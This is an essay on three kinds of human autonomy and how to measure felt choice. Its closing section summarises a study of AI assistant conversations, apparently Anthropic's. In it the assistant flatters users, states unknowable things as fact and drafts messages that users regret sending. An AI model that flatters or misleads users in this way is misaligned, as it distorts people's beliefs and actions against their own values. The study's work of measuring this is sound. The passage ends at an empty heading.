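# Perceived choice, practical power and control over systems: three kinds of autonomy and how advanced AI may change them

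## What the three kinds of autonomy are

Autonomy means governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines it as the capacity to live by one's own reasons and motives, free of manipulation and other distorting outside forces. Kant built his ethics on the idea, and Mill made it central to his liberalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that everyday use blurs personal, moral and political autonomy, which philosophers keep apart. The same word therefore covers being content with how one lives, being able to leave a bad job, and having a say in the rules.

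A hypothetical courier delivers meals through an app and likes the work. She decides each morning whether to ride and for how long, and if asked, she would say she chose this life. She has no savings, and no other job on offer would cover her rent, so she cannot afford to leave. An algorithm sets her pay for each delivery. She had no part in designing it and has no way to object to it.

*Perceived choice* is a person's sense that they choose what they do and endorse it. *Practical power* is their ability to change the constraints they face and to refuse what others demand without consequences they can't bear. *Control over systems* is their influence, alone or with others, over the institutions, markets and technologies that determine which options people have. For example, a woman who works through an online platform may have plenty of perceived choice but little practical power, because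 refusing the platform's terms means missing her rent, and no control over the platform itself.

If the courier had a year's savings and two standing job offers, but rode only because she would feel guilty giving up the family trade, she would have practical power and very little sense of choosing. If instead she were in debt and hated the work, but sat on a couriers' council that negotiates the pay formula with the company, she would have some control over the system that governs her, though she could neither leave the job nor enjoy it. The three kinds of autonomy do affect one another over time. A council that wins higher pay helps its members save, and savings make it easier to refuse work. But how much she has of one kind does not show how much she has of the others.

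*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses two similar cases from the philosopher Marina Oshana. In the first, a wife values being subservient, has reflected on it and finds her life wholly gratifying. She has no say in the family's money or major decisions, and none of the skills or connections that would let her change her situation. In the second, a professionally successful and financially independent woman's deepest wish is to defer to a controlling partner, but she does not live that way. Oshana holds that the first woman lacks autonomy and the second has it, because governing oneself means having the actual power to manage one's affairs. Another philosopher, John Christman, instead requires that a person be competent and that, after sustained reflection, she would still recognise her values as her own. On his conditions, the first woman is autonomous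 and the second is not.

Both views face objections. Oshana's view has trouble accounting for people who live under severe constraint but still hold to plans and commitments that are plainly their own. It also risks reserving the word "autonomous" for lives that a theorist approves of, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about all views of this type. Against accounts that rest on reflection, critics reply that oppression can distort people's reflection as easily as the desires it is supposed to check. An assessor can make considerable progress without settling this dispute. The contented wife has high perceived choice and low practical power, and both facts matter whichever of them counts as autonomy. Neither case concerns who makes the rules of marriage, property or work, which needs its own heading.

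This threefold division sorts accounts from separate literatures on the psychology of motivation, on freedom and bargaining, and on political power. No single founding text sets it out, but some of its distinctions appear in print. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) distinguishes personal autonomy from the sense of autonomy, which can be mistaken, and from collective and political autonomy.

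### A working vocabulary

A *preference* is a ranking of one thing above another, as when the courier prefers evening shifts to mornings. Her *option set* is the range of actions or lives actually open to her at a given time. A person can get what she prefers from a poor option set, though she may seem to lack nothing, and people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have (an *adaptive preference*). An option set can also be large but poor. The courier can choose among dozens of shifts a week, but the pay for all of them is calculated by the same formula.

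*Coercion* is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than a stated baseline. Rubel and colleagues give the example of an employer who tells an employee to keep working unpaid after clocking out or be fired. The employee prefers to keep the job, but that preference does not make the choice autonomous. The baseline here is a job in which the employer pays for every hour worked. The baseline is less obvious for the courier. A low rate does not make her worse off than if the platform had never existed, but it may well make her worse off than under fair terms, so anyone who calls the rate coercive has to say which baseline they are using.

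*Domination* is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. Suppose the platform can close her account without giving a reason. Even if it has never done so and she never thinks about it, she is in a weaker position than a courier whose contract requires a reason and a hearing.

Two older terms, *negative liberty* and *positive liberty*, come from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative liberty is the absence of constraints that other people impose. Positive liberty, as Rubel and colleagues use the term, is the actual ability to do what one wishes. In their example, nobody may be stopping you from making a film, but you may still lack the money and the contacts. Similarly, no one forbids the courier to leave, so she has the negative liberty to go, but without savings she lacks the positive liberty. Some writers instead use positive freedom to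 mean something close to autonomy itself. Oshana, following the political theorist Philip Pettit, objects that both notions concern freedom of choice and leave out the freedom of the chooser. A person can have the resources to act and meet no interference, yet still have to arrange her life around someone who could interfere. Practical power therefore depends both on the options a person has and on who could take them away.

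*Advanced AI* means AI systems able to do most economically valuable mental work, together with the systems now approaching that. The definition is loose at the lower end because a system can change what a worker is able to refuse, or how a customer decides, well before it can do most jobs. *Delegation* is letting another person or an AI system decide or act on one's behalf. The algorithm that sets the courier's pay need not be advanced, since a fixed table of rates would give her no more say. When people attribute a harm to AI, it helps to ask whether those using the system would have caused the same harm with a simpler tool.

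Engineers also call machines autonomous, meaning that they can operate without outside control. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this functional autonomy and attribute it to robot vacuum cleaners. Human autonomy, in their sense, also requires the ability to weigh reasons and to say no to one's own impulses. A machine can gain functional autonomy without anyone losing human autonomy.

### How other divisions cut the same ground

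Catriona Mackenzie sets out the fullest of the existing schemes in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). She thinks philosophers went wrong by treating autonomy as a single concept with one set of necessary and sufficient conditions. They traded counterexamples for decades without agreeing, partly, she argues, because people use the concept for different purposes in different settings. She proposes three dimensions of autonomy that are distinct but causally dependent on one another.

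Self-determination is having the personal and political liberties, and the worthwhile opportunities, to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life. Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that fit one's "practical identity", Mackenzie's term (after the philosopher Christine Korsgaard) for a person's sense of who she is and what she is committed to. It requires both competence and *authenticity*, which means that the values a person acts on are her own. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. It involves being answerable for one's reasons, having attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust, and being recognized by others. Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, counts seven conditions across the three dimensions.

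Self-determination corresponds fairly well to practical power, but self-governance and self-authorization fit less neatly. Perceived choice is a feeling and a judgement about one's own conduct, and a person can have it while failing Mackenzie's test of self-governance. If the app's prompts have trained the courier to want the late shifts without her noticing, her sense of choosing is real, but the want may not be authentic. Self-authorization is closer to perceived choice because it is partly an attitude to oneself, but it also requires recognition from other people. Authenticity is best treated as a check on how far an assessor can rely on a person's sense of choosing.

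Mackenzie's scheme has no separate dimension for control over systems. She lists freedom to engage in political participation among the liberties that self-determination needs, and she writes at length about workplaces, families and states whose hierarchies thwart people. She treats these mainly as conditions that a just society should correct, which is a separate question from how much influence a given person has over them. The freedom to participate does not guarantee influence. The courier may vote in every election without changing her pay formula. Political autonomy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as having one's decisions "respected, honored, and heeded within a political context", is closer to control over systems, but it is still too narrow for the courier's case because a company sets her pay.

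Penczek argues that anyone using the scheme to judge particular decisions needs to add at least one more condition, that the decision itself coheres with the person's practical identity. Someone can have the skills and the authentic values and still sign something that fits neither. The same caution applies to perceived choice, since a courier can endorse her working life in general without endorsing the new terms she clicked through last week.

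A simpler division, designed for AI policy, has only two dimensions. Authenticity, the internal one, means that a person's beliefs and values are her own. Agency, the external one, means that she can act on them and has meaningful options. These closely match Mackenzie's self-governance and self-determination. The distinction is useful because the two need different remedies. A ban on manipulative design, for example, protects authenticity but does not help someone who lacks alternatives. For this report, the division has two gaps. It omits the feeling of choosing, which may be present or absent whether or not a person's values are authentic. It also treats a person's power over her own life and her influence over the arrangements around it as a single thing, agency. This leaves the demand that "humans" keep control of AI ambiguous. The demand could concern a driver who cannot override a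 car, an organisation whose procedures leave its staff nothing to decide, or a world in which no human holds power any longer. The driver lacks practical power, and better brakes would help only in that case. The world without human power is a loss of control over systems, and the organisation may involve both.

A third set of terms comes from engineering, via the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Freedom is the range of actions open to an agent, like the degrees of freedom of a robot arm. Control is the use of that freedom to reach a goal, and it also requires understanding, because people can't steer what they can't predict. Autonomy is control over one's own decisions. People lose it when someone else systematically shapes their actions towards a goal they don't share. On these definitions, a person held at gunpoint has lost autonomy but is still free to do anything, whereas being chained up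 takes away freedom. Odysseus gave up freedom to keep his autonomy when he asked to be tied to the mast.

Freedom in this sense is nearly the same as the set of options a person has. The two schemes differ in the gunman case, because practical power also depends on what would happen to someone who refused. A victim who could say no but would die for it has no practical power to refuse. Control can be exercised over anything from a thermostat to a government, so it can fall under either practical power or control over systems, depending on what the person is steering. The requirement of understanding is worth keeping, because the courier cannot see how her pay is worked out, which makes it hard for her to plan around the formula and even harder to argue against it. Autonomy in this scheme depends on whose goal is being pursued. A person under skilled influence may not notice it, so she can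 lose autonomy in this sense while her perceived choice stays intact.

### The order of work

An assessor should first specify whose autonomy is in question, and over what. Mackenzie distinguishes three levels: a single decision, a domain such as work or family, and a life as a whole. A person can be autonomous at one level but not at another. Rubel and colleagues imagine Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but lacks autonomy over her work assignments, because her employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for a change. They also imagine Bari, who has no money, lives in an isolated community and must cook, care for relatives and obey her husband. She has wide latitude in how she does these things, so she is autonomous in many small decisions but not in her life as a whole. The courier's working life is more like Bari's, since she chooses her hours freely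 but cannot change the terms she works under.

An assessor also needs to weigh how important the "what" is. Laitinen and Sahlgren repeat an old comparison between restricting someone's religion, which is grave, and making them stop at a red light, which hardly counts as a violation of autonomy. Counting each as one constraint would be misleading. The "whose" may also be a group. Couriers might be able to change a pay formula together even if none of them could do it alone, so an assessor who only asks each courier what they can change individually will miss this collective power.

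Each kind of autonomy needs its own test. The main evidence of perceived choice is what the courier says when asked specific questions, since she may feel that she chooses her hours but not her pay. To judge her practical power, the assessor has to find out what would happen if she refused, by looking at her savings, her debts and the other work she could get, not at how cheerful she is. Control over systems depends on whether the pay rule has ever changed because couriers wanted it to, and her freedom to log off at noon is irrelevant to that.

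The assessor compares the answers last, because the comparison is informative only if the first answer has not influenced the others. The courier has high perceived choice but low practical power, which could mean that she has lowered her hopes to match her prospects, or that she likes riding a bicycle. The assessor cannot tell which from the pattern alone, and so should ask what she would do if she had a year's rent in the bank.

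## How to measure whether people feel they choose

The courier would say she chose this life. To compare her with other couriers, or with herself a year from now, an assessor needs to ask the same question each time. Survey researchers usually ask everyone one broad question about freedom. Psychologists more often ask why a person does a particular activity and score the reasons. The courier could score high on the first measure and low on the second if she feels free in general but is going out to work tonight only because she is worried about the rent.

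### One question about freedom

The best-known survey question about perceived choice comes from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in waves since 1981. Interviewers explain that some people feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives, while others feel that what they do has no real effect on what happens to them. Respondents then rate their own freedom of choice and control from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). People seem to have little trouble answering. *How much freedom of choice and control (Q48)* (2023), an entry in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue, lists valid answers for all 1,200 respondents in Iraq in 2018.

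The World Database of Happiness' *Study Sarracino (2008)* reports an average answer of 6.65, with a standard deviation of 2.44, for adults in 39 countries between 1990 and 2001. A courier who answers 9 is about one standard deviation above that average, and one who answers 4 is slightly more than one below it.

The item awkwardly combines choice with control. The courier chooses her hours but has no influence on what a delivery pays. She might answer 8 if she is thinking of her hours or 3 if she is thinking of her pay, and the interviewer wouldn't know which she had in mind. The control part concerns whether she thinks her efforts make a difference. Psychologists call this *locus of control*, and it is separate from perceived choice.

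Gallup, the American polling company, asks people whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The question doesn't mention control. In 2025, a median of 82% of people across 138 countries said they were satisfied and 17% said they were dissatisfied. Median satisfaction was 71% when the series began in 2006, fell to 65% in 2008 as the financial crisis began, and has stayed near 80% since 2017. Satisfaction rose most in former Eastern Bloc countries and fell in some established democracies.

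Gallup's percentages measure how satisfied people are with their freedom, not how much freedom they have, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries by how free people are. A writer at Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the American figures are low because Americans have become less free. But people who grew up with a freedom may also hold it to a higher standard than people who won it recently. The percentages fit either explanation.

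### Scoring a person's reasons

In self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, people act autonomously when they willingly endorse what they do. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with independence. A man who lets his sister handle his money because he trusts her judgement is acting autonomously. A freelancer who works out of dread lacks autonomy despite having no boss.

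The theory grew out of Deci's experiments in the early 1970s, which showed that paying people for something they already enjoyed could reduce their desire to keep doing it. Researchers later found that deadlines, surveillance and controlling language could have the same effect. But people also do things out of guilt, or because they think them important, and a simple split between enjoyment and reward doesn't cover those motives. In 1989, Ryan and James Connell therefore arranged the motives along a continuum from controlled to autonomous.

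*The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), a set of scales and scoring instructions on the theory's website, has four main categories of reasons for acting. *External* regulation means acting for a reward, to avoid punishment or because someone demands it. *Introjected* regulation means enforcing a demand on oneself through guilt, shame or pride, without accepting it as one's own. *Identified* regulation means acting because one accepts the activity as personally important, even if it is no fun. *Intrinsic* motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. The children's version includes matching reasons for doing homework, such as avoiding trouble, not wanting to feel bad about oneself, wanting to understand the subject, and having fun.

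Respondents rate how true each reason is for them. Researchers average the ratings within each category, then combine the averages into a Relative Autonomy Index. The original weights are −2, −1, +1 and +2. On the children's scale, which runs from 1 to 4, a courier might answer like this:

| Category | A reason she might give | Her average rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | The app will offer me fewer jobs if I stay home | 3 | −2 | −6 |
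| Introjected | I would feel like a quitter | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Identified | Earning my own living matters to me | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Intrinsic | I enjoy riding | 2 | +2 | +4 |
| **Index** | | | | **−1** |

With these ratings, the index ranges from −9 to +9, so her score of −1 is slightly on the controlled side of the middle. Some versions add *integrated* regulation, in which a person has made a value fit with the rest of who she is, or *amotivation*, which is having no real reason. The children's scales leave out integration because it is unlikely to happen so early in life. Adult scales usually run from 1 to 7, which widens the range of possible scores, so raw scores from different questionnaires can't be compared directly.

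The weights are a convention, and other versions drop them. *TSRQ complete* (2022), the guide to a questionnaire about medical treatment and health habits, describes subtracting the average for controlled reasons from the average for autonomous ones. The courier's averages are both 2.5, so her score becomes 0, although nothing about her has changed. An assessor who treats zero as the line between free and unfree would classify her differently depending on which manual they used.

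In *Evaluating the Dimensionality of the Relative Autonomy Continuum*, Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2015) collected every item they could find from existing scales, reduced them to 38 plain statements, kept 35 after initial tests, and had American and Russian samples rate their reasons for studying. Weighted and unweighted scores predicted well-being equally well, so they recommend the unweighted version, which makes fewer assumptions. They also found two forms of introjection: working to feel proud is closer to the autonomous end of the continuum than working to avoid shame, though the original children's questionnaire puts both in one category.

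Some psychologists would abandon the single index. Chemolli and Gagné argued in 2014 that the motives differ in kind, so subtracting some from others to place a person at one point on a line makes no sense. Their complaint has some force, because a courier who rates every reason 1 scores zero, and so does one who rates every reason 4, although the first barely knows why she rides and the second has strong, opposing motives. Sheldon and colleagues reply that the categories do fall in the predicted order, with neighbours correlating more than distant ones, and that subtracting opposite ends of such an order is much like reversing the score of a negatively worded question. That is a reasonable defence of the index as a predictor across many people. For judging one person, the four separate averages are more useful, and reporting them takes no extra work.

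Each questionnaire covers a particular behaviour or class of behaviours, and its designers do not treat the results as stable personality traits. An assessor should therefore have the courier rate her reasons for riding separately from her reasons for accepting the latest pay terms.

### What the answers predict

These measures would matter less if they were unrelated to how people's lives go. *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (Inglehart and colleagues, 2008) used national surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. It interprets its regressions as showing that growing wealth, democracy and tolerance made people feel freer to choose, which in turn made them happier. The data fit this explanation, but they are national averages from decades in which much else changed. People in a good mood may also rate both their freedom of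 choice and their happiness more highly.

For individuals, Verme (2009), in *Happiness, freedom and control*, found that the World Values Survey item predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did. He argues that people who believe results depend on their own effort and skill value freedom of choice more than people who put results down to fate, because they expect to get something out of choosing. If he is right, the item is a strong predictor partly because it captures both perceived choice and belief in one's own control. That helps in forecasting life satisfaction but makes it harder to isolate perceived choice. The questionnaire's layout may also strengthen the correlation, since in the most recent wave the life-satisfaction question comes directly after the freedom question and has the same ten-point format.

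A newer analysis, *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters*, gives a better idea of the size of the link. It applied several machine-learning methods to survey data on people whose children had left home, and counted how often each variable was selected as a predictor. For life satisfaction, the freedom item was selected every time, along with marital status, health, national pride and a few others. For happiness, health had the largest standardised coefficient, at 0.215, and freedom came next. So a person one standard deviation higher on felt freedom (about two and a half points on the ten-point scale in the older international data) was less than 0.215 of a standard deviation happier, with the other predictors held constant. That difference is real but modest, and far too small to infer one person's felt freedom from how happy she seems.

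Workplace evidence comes mostly from research on self-determination theory. *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and McAnally Star, 2026) pooled 192 studies. Employees whose managers supported their psychological needs reported more satisfaction of those needs. This was associated with more autonomous motivation, which was in turn associated with better outcomes such as engagement and job satisfaction. Support was also indirectly linked to less burnout and turnover. The strength of these relationships differed by type of work and employee, and earlier reviews had also found a lot of unexplained variation between studies. A model that fits pooled correlations does not prove that each step causes the next, particularly when the same employees report both their motives and their well-being.

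Sheldon and colleagues found that autonomous motives helped students' well-being more than controlled motives harmed it. Among the separate categories, intrinsic and introjected motivation best predicted well-being. This is some evidence against the original weights, which count external pressure twice as heavily as introjected motives such as guilt. It also suggests that a courier who rides because she would despise herself for stopping may be worse off than her index score implies.

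None of this shows that the feeling is accurate. Sheldon and colleagues say their measure reveals whether a person believes in her own free will, and that this belief benefits people whether or not it is true. A contented person with no alternatives could therefore have a high index and high life satisfaction, and the correlations above would still hold.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Suppose the courier wanted to be a nurse at eighteen, could not afford the training, and now tells everyone that nursing is a miserable job. The political theorist Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he described adaptive preferences as the product of a process that a person is unaware of and that relieves the frustration of wanting what she cannot have. He contrasted it with deliberate character planning,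 in which someone recognizes her limits and tries to develop wants she can satisfy. Someone who does this tends to find more to like in what she has, whereas someone with adaptive preferences thinks less of what she has missed.

Elster asked when satisfying people's wants is a sound basis for justice. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with what happens to the most deprived people when governments measure welfare by contentment. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, and Sen did not believe they were that much healthier. He thought they had learned to expect little and to complain less. He concluded that policymakers should focus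 on what people are able to do and be, and treat their contentment as weak evidence of it.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed this approach with Sen, describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The kiln paid men more and never considered women for better jobs, and Jayamma seemed to regard this as just how things were. A survey of how satisfied she was with her freedom might well have missed the problem. Nussbaum responded by drawing up a list of capabilities that every person should have, so that a government could see what Jayamma lacked without waiting for her to object.

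The percentage of people who tell Gallup they are satisfied with their freedom can rise because people gain options or because they stop hoping for them. Isaiah Berlin found the same defect in his own definition of freedom. He had described a person as unfree when others block what she wants to do, which implies that she can become free by ceasing to want it, and that a ruler can liberate his subjects by training them to desire only what he allows. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin compared giving up unattainable desires to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. In his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he corrected the definition so that freedom depends on how many options are open to people, whether or not they want to take them. Pettit later argued that ingratiating oneself with the powerful is a similar false route to freedom.

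That does not make every adjustment suspect. Someone who gives up on playing professional football at thirty and comes to love coaching has adapted to a limit, but it would be absurd to discount his happiness for that reason. An assessor needs a way to tell his case from Jayamma's. Philosophers have looked for one both in what people think of their own desires and in where those desires came from.

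### Endorsing a desire and knowing its history

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Two addicts both crave a drug, but one hates the craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is glad of it. Frankfurt held that the craving is external to the first addict but not to the second, who has made it his own. Wanting a particular desire to lead to action is a *second-order volition*. Accounts of this type are called hierarchical because they describe people as judging their lower-level desires by higher-level ones.

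Frankfurt's account resembles the Relative Autonomy Index. The index distinguishes identified motives, which a person endorses, from introjected ones, which push her while part of her resists. Frankfurt's account also shares the index's weakness. Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire should gain authority merely by being about another desire. If a lower desire needs approval from a higher one before it counts as a person's own, the higher one seems to need approval too, and so on. Higher desires can also adapt to a person's circumstances, so Jayamma might have been glad that she did not want more.

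John Christman therefore proposed, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. It is her own if she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. To keep the test from being too easy to pass, he also required that nothing in her situation had disabled her capacity to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

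An assessor can apply a rough version of Christman's test. If a year of prompts and bonuses has led the courier to prefer late shifts, the assessor can show her the record of those prompts and what they were designed to do. The preference fails the test if she is angry and says she would have switched the notifications off had she known. If she shrugs and says the nights are quieter anyway, that is some evidence in the preference's favour, though the prompts could also have produced her indifference.

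The wording works poorly for people who once resisted and are now glad they were overruled. A woman whose parents forced her to practise the piano, and who now cannot imagine life without it, did resist the development of her love of music. Christman's later test is whether she would still recognise that love as her own after reflecting on how she came by it. This deals with the pianist's case but not with the objection that oppression can distort reflection. It also requires biographical detail that ordinary surveys don't collect. Questions about history are best kept for interviews about particular choices, where the assessor already has some reason to suspect outside pressure.

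### The charge of paternalism

All these tests let an outsider doubt what a person says about her own life. Many feminist philosophers who share Nussbaum's concern with women's poverty dislike the implications. If the courier's contentment is a symptom, her opinion on what should be done about it seems to count for less, and people whom others already ignore are the most likely to be told this.

Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) objects to portraying women in restrictive communities as dupes. In a Sufi community in Delhi, she describes women who live in seclusion and veil in public. They complained about the discomfort and lost schooling, but they also valued the modesty and standing that veiling gave them. They had little room to refuse, but they understood their situation well and were bargaining within it. An outsider would have had to hear their complaints as well as their endorsement,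 and not dismiss the endorsement as conditioning, to see that they were weighing the benefits of veiling against its drawbacks.

Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who put up with deprivation usually keep their capacity to run their lives. A woman who eats last may do so to protect her marriage or feed her children, and she may think the custom unjust. Khader defines worrying preferences as those that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we have reason to expect would change under better conditions. A person can have such preferences and still be rational and able to think for herself. In these cases, Khader advises widening the person's options and working out any change together with her.

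Elizabeth Barnes raised a related objection from the philosophy of disability in 2009. She argued that when non-disabled people treat disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive, they assume that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. It is easy to apply the label to anyone whose life one would not want.

Defenders of Sen and Nussbaum can reasonably reply that taking every report of contentment at face value also harms people. A government that only asked Jayamma whether she was satisfied would have left her pay unchanged. Khader's approach also requires judgement, because someone has to decide what basic flourishing includes. Her critics can fairly call that a gentler form of the same paternalism.

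Distinguishing perceived choice from practical power partly eases this dispute. An assessor should not lower the courier's score for perceived choice because her savings are low. The assessor may doubt that her report is good evidence of her options, but that doubt does not justify overriding her decisions. It is harder to decide how much weight her contentment should carry when she has little power to refuse, and the assessor needs more than a survey score to do so.

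### Checks on a contented answer

The easiest check is to ask about the alternatives a person has turned down. An interviewer could ask a courier what other work she considered, why she rejected it, and what would have to change for her to take it. Elster's contrast helps in interpreting the answers. If she can say what is good about a warehouse job and still prefers cycling, her preference looks like a considered one. Contempt for every job she could not get would be a warning sign, as would being unable to name any alternative. But she may also know the local warehouse better than the interviewer does, so the interviewer should ask for specifics before concluding that her answer is sour grapes, and should ask again when her manager is not around.

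Observing what happens when options change is more informative. If couriers who praised the job leave in large numbers once a town gets free nursing training, some of their earlier praise probably reflected a lack of alternatives. Khader's third condition predicts this shift. But Elster noted that people also learn from new experience. A courier who tries nursing and comes to love it has learned something about nursing, and her earlier love of cycling may have been sound. He suggested checking whether the change reverses when the new option disappears. Preferences that change back look adaptive, since those that come from learning tend to last.

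A before-and-after comparison needs a group whose options did not change, as American figures on satisfaction with personal freedom show. Gallup reports that women's satisfaction fell sharply between 2021 and 2022, when its fieldwork coincided with *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Between 2020 and 2024, women's satisfaction fell 16 points, from 82% to 66%, but men's also fell 11 points, from 88% to 77%, according to Reason. Sampling error alone could produce the difference of about five points if Gallup interviewed its usual thousand or so adults a year. Gallup also draws a new sample each time, so it can't tell which women changed their minds. A stronger design follows the same people through a change that affects only some of them, or assigns the change at random, as experimenters do when they give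 only half their participants an AI assistant.

Comparisons between countries need the most caution. *Not much of a free world. But at least optimistic*, by Gallup International, a polling association unconnected with Gallup, warns that people sometimes report the most freedom where they have the least. Its question was about political freedoms, and fear of the authorities is an obvious reason to give a safe answer, but politeness and modest expectations can also distort answers about private life. People in different places may also use the same scale differently. For *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, and the Chinese respondents rated themselves higher. Respondents also rated several fictional people with different amounts of political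 say. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the fictional people, the Mexican respondents came out higher.

Researchers with longer questionnaires can test for the problem statistically by checking whether the items relate to one another in the same way everywhere. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) did this for a life-satisfaction scale in 65 nations and 40 languages. The tests need several items, so they can't be used on the single questions that Gallup and the World Values Survey use. Scales that measure people's reasons for acting do better, and Sheldon and colleagues found the same order of motives in their American and Russian data. However, Hagger and McAnally Star found that the links between motivation and outcomes at work varied with a country's culture and wealth. An earlier review had found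 no cultural difference in the basic correlation between managers' support and workplace outcomes.

Answers to a single question are usually safer to compare over time within one country than between two countries. An assessor comparing couriers in Warsaw and Manila should also ask them to rate fictional couriers, such as one who can decline any job without penalty and one whose account closes after three refusals. If the Manila couriers rate both fictional couriers as freer than the Warsaw couriers do, part of any difference in how the two groups rate themselves comes from how they use the scale.

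## How AI assistants affect felt choice and the choices people make

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of how AI assistants affect people's own judgement. The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They had only transcripts, so they could not ask users whether they felt free. They looked for exchanges that might lead people to believe, judge or act in ways they would later regret, including exchanges the users seemed to like.

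### Conversations that could lead people astray

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might press them, without their noticing, to rank economic needs above the forest, which they would not have done on their own. Or they might know the facts and their own values but, short of time, let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates their position.

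The definition takes a person's circumstances as given, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as situationally empowered. The measure therefore tests for authenticity and accurate beliefs, but hardly at all for practical power. The courier could pass it even if she couldn't afford to leave her job. If an assistant had persuaded her of something false, she could fail it while feeling entirely free.

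The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, so they mostly rated *potential*, meaning how much room a conversation gives for each kind of distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. Reality distortion potential is severe when the assistant confirms a delusion or invents facts. Value judgement distortion potential is severe when a user systematically hands moral questions to the assistant, and action distortion potential is severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of their life.

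Severe cases were rare. In one week of December 2025, reality distortion potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential of the other two kinds was less common, though each occurred in more than 0.01% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential at that rate. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

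Most often the assistant flattered users by emphatically agreeing with what they already suspected, or stated as fact things nobody could know, such as what an absent partner was thinking. It seldom invented things outright. Users usually asked for a verdict on whether they were in the wrong, or for the exact words to send to a boyfriend, and they rarely pushed back on the reply.

A few transcripts showed signs that the potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations a user had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had apparently acted in a way inconsistent with their values. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message have no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

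Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than other conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10%. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June can't explain all of the rise, which was too gradual. A shift towards personal topics doesn't explain it either, since rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have sent feedback about errors, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

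Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. When there were signs of actual harm, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average, but those who had acted or judged against their own values approved much less often, in many cases because they had come to regret it. People are much less likely to notice that one of their beliefs is false than that a message didn't sound like them. These ratings are good evidence that user satisfaction is a poor way to detect when users have adopted false beliefs.

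Developers often train assistants using a *preference model*, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. A preference model that learned from approval alone might reward distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgement. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. The training signal was not as bad as the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it gave little protection against the behaviour.

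The study covers one company's product, and other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Two of its four authors worked for that company. The ratings came from a Claude model, which agreed with human raters to within one level more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of mild counts as agreeing with a rating of moderate, and the trend depends on where the line between those two falls. The study didn't randomly assign users to an assistant or follow them afterwards, so it can't show whether Claude left them worse off than a friend, a horoscope or an internet forum would have.

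### When a system leaves one option

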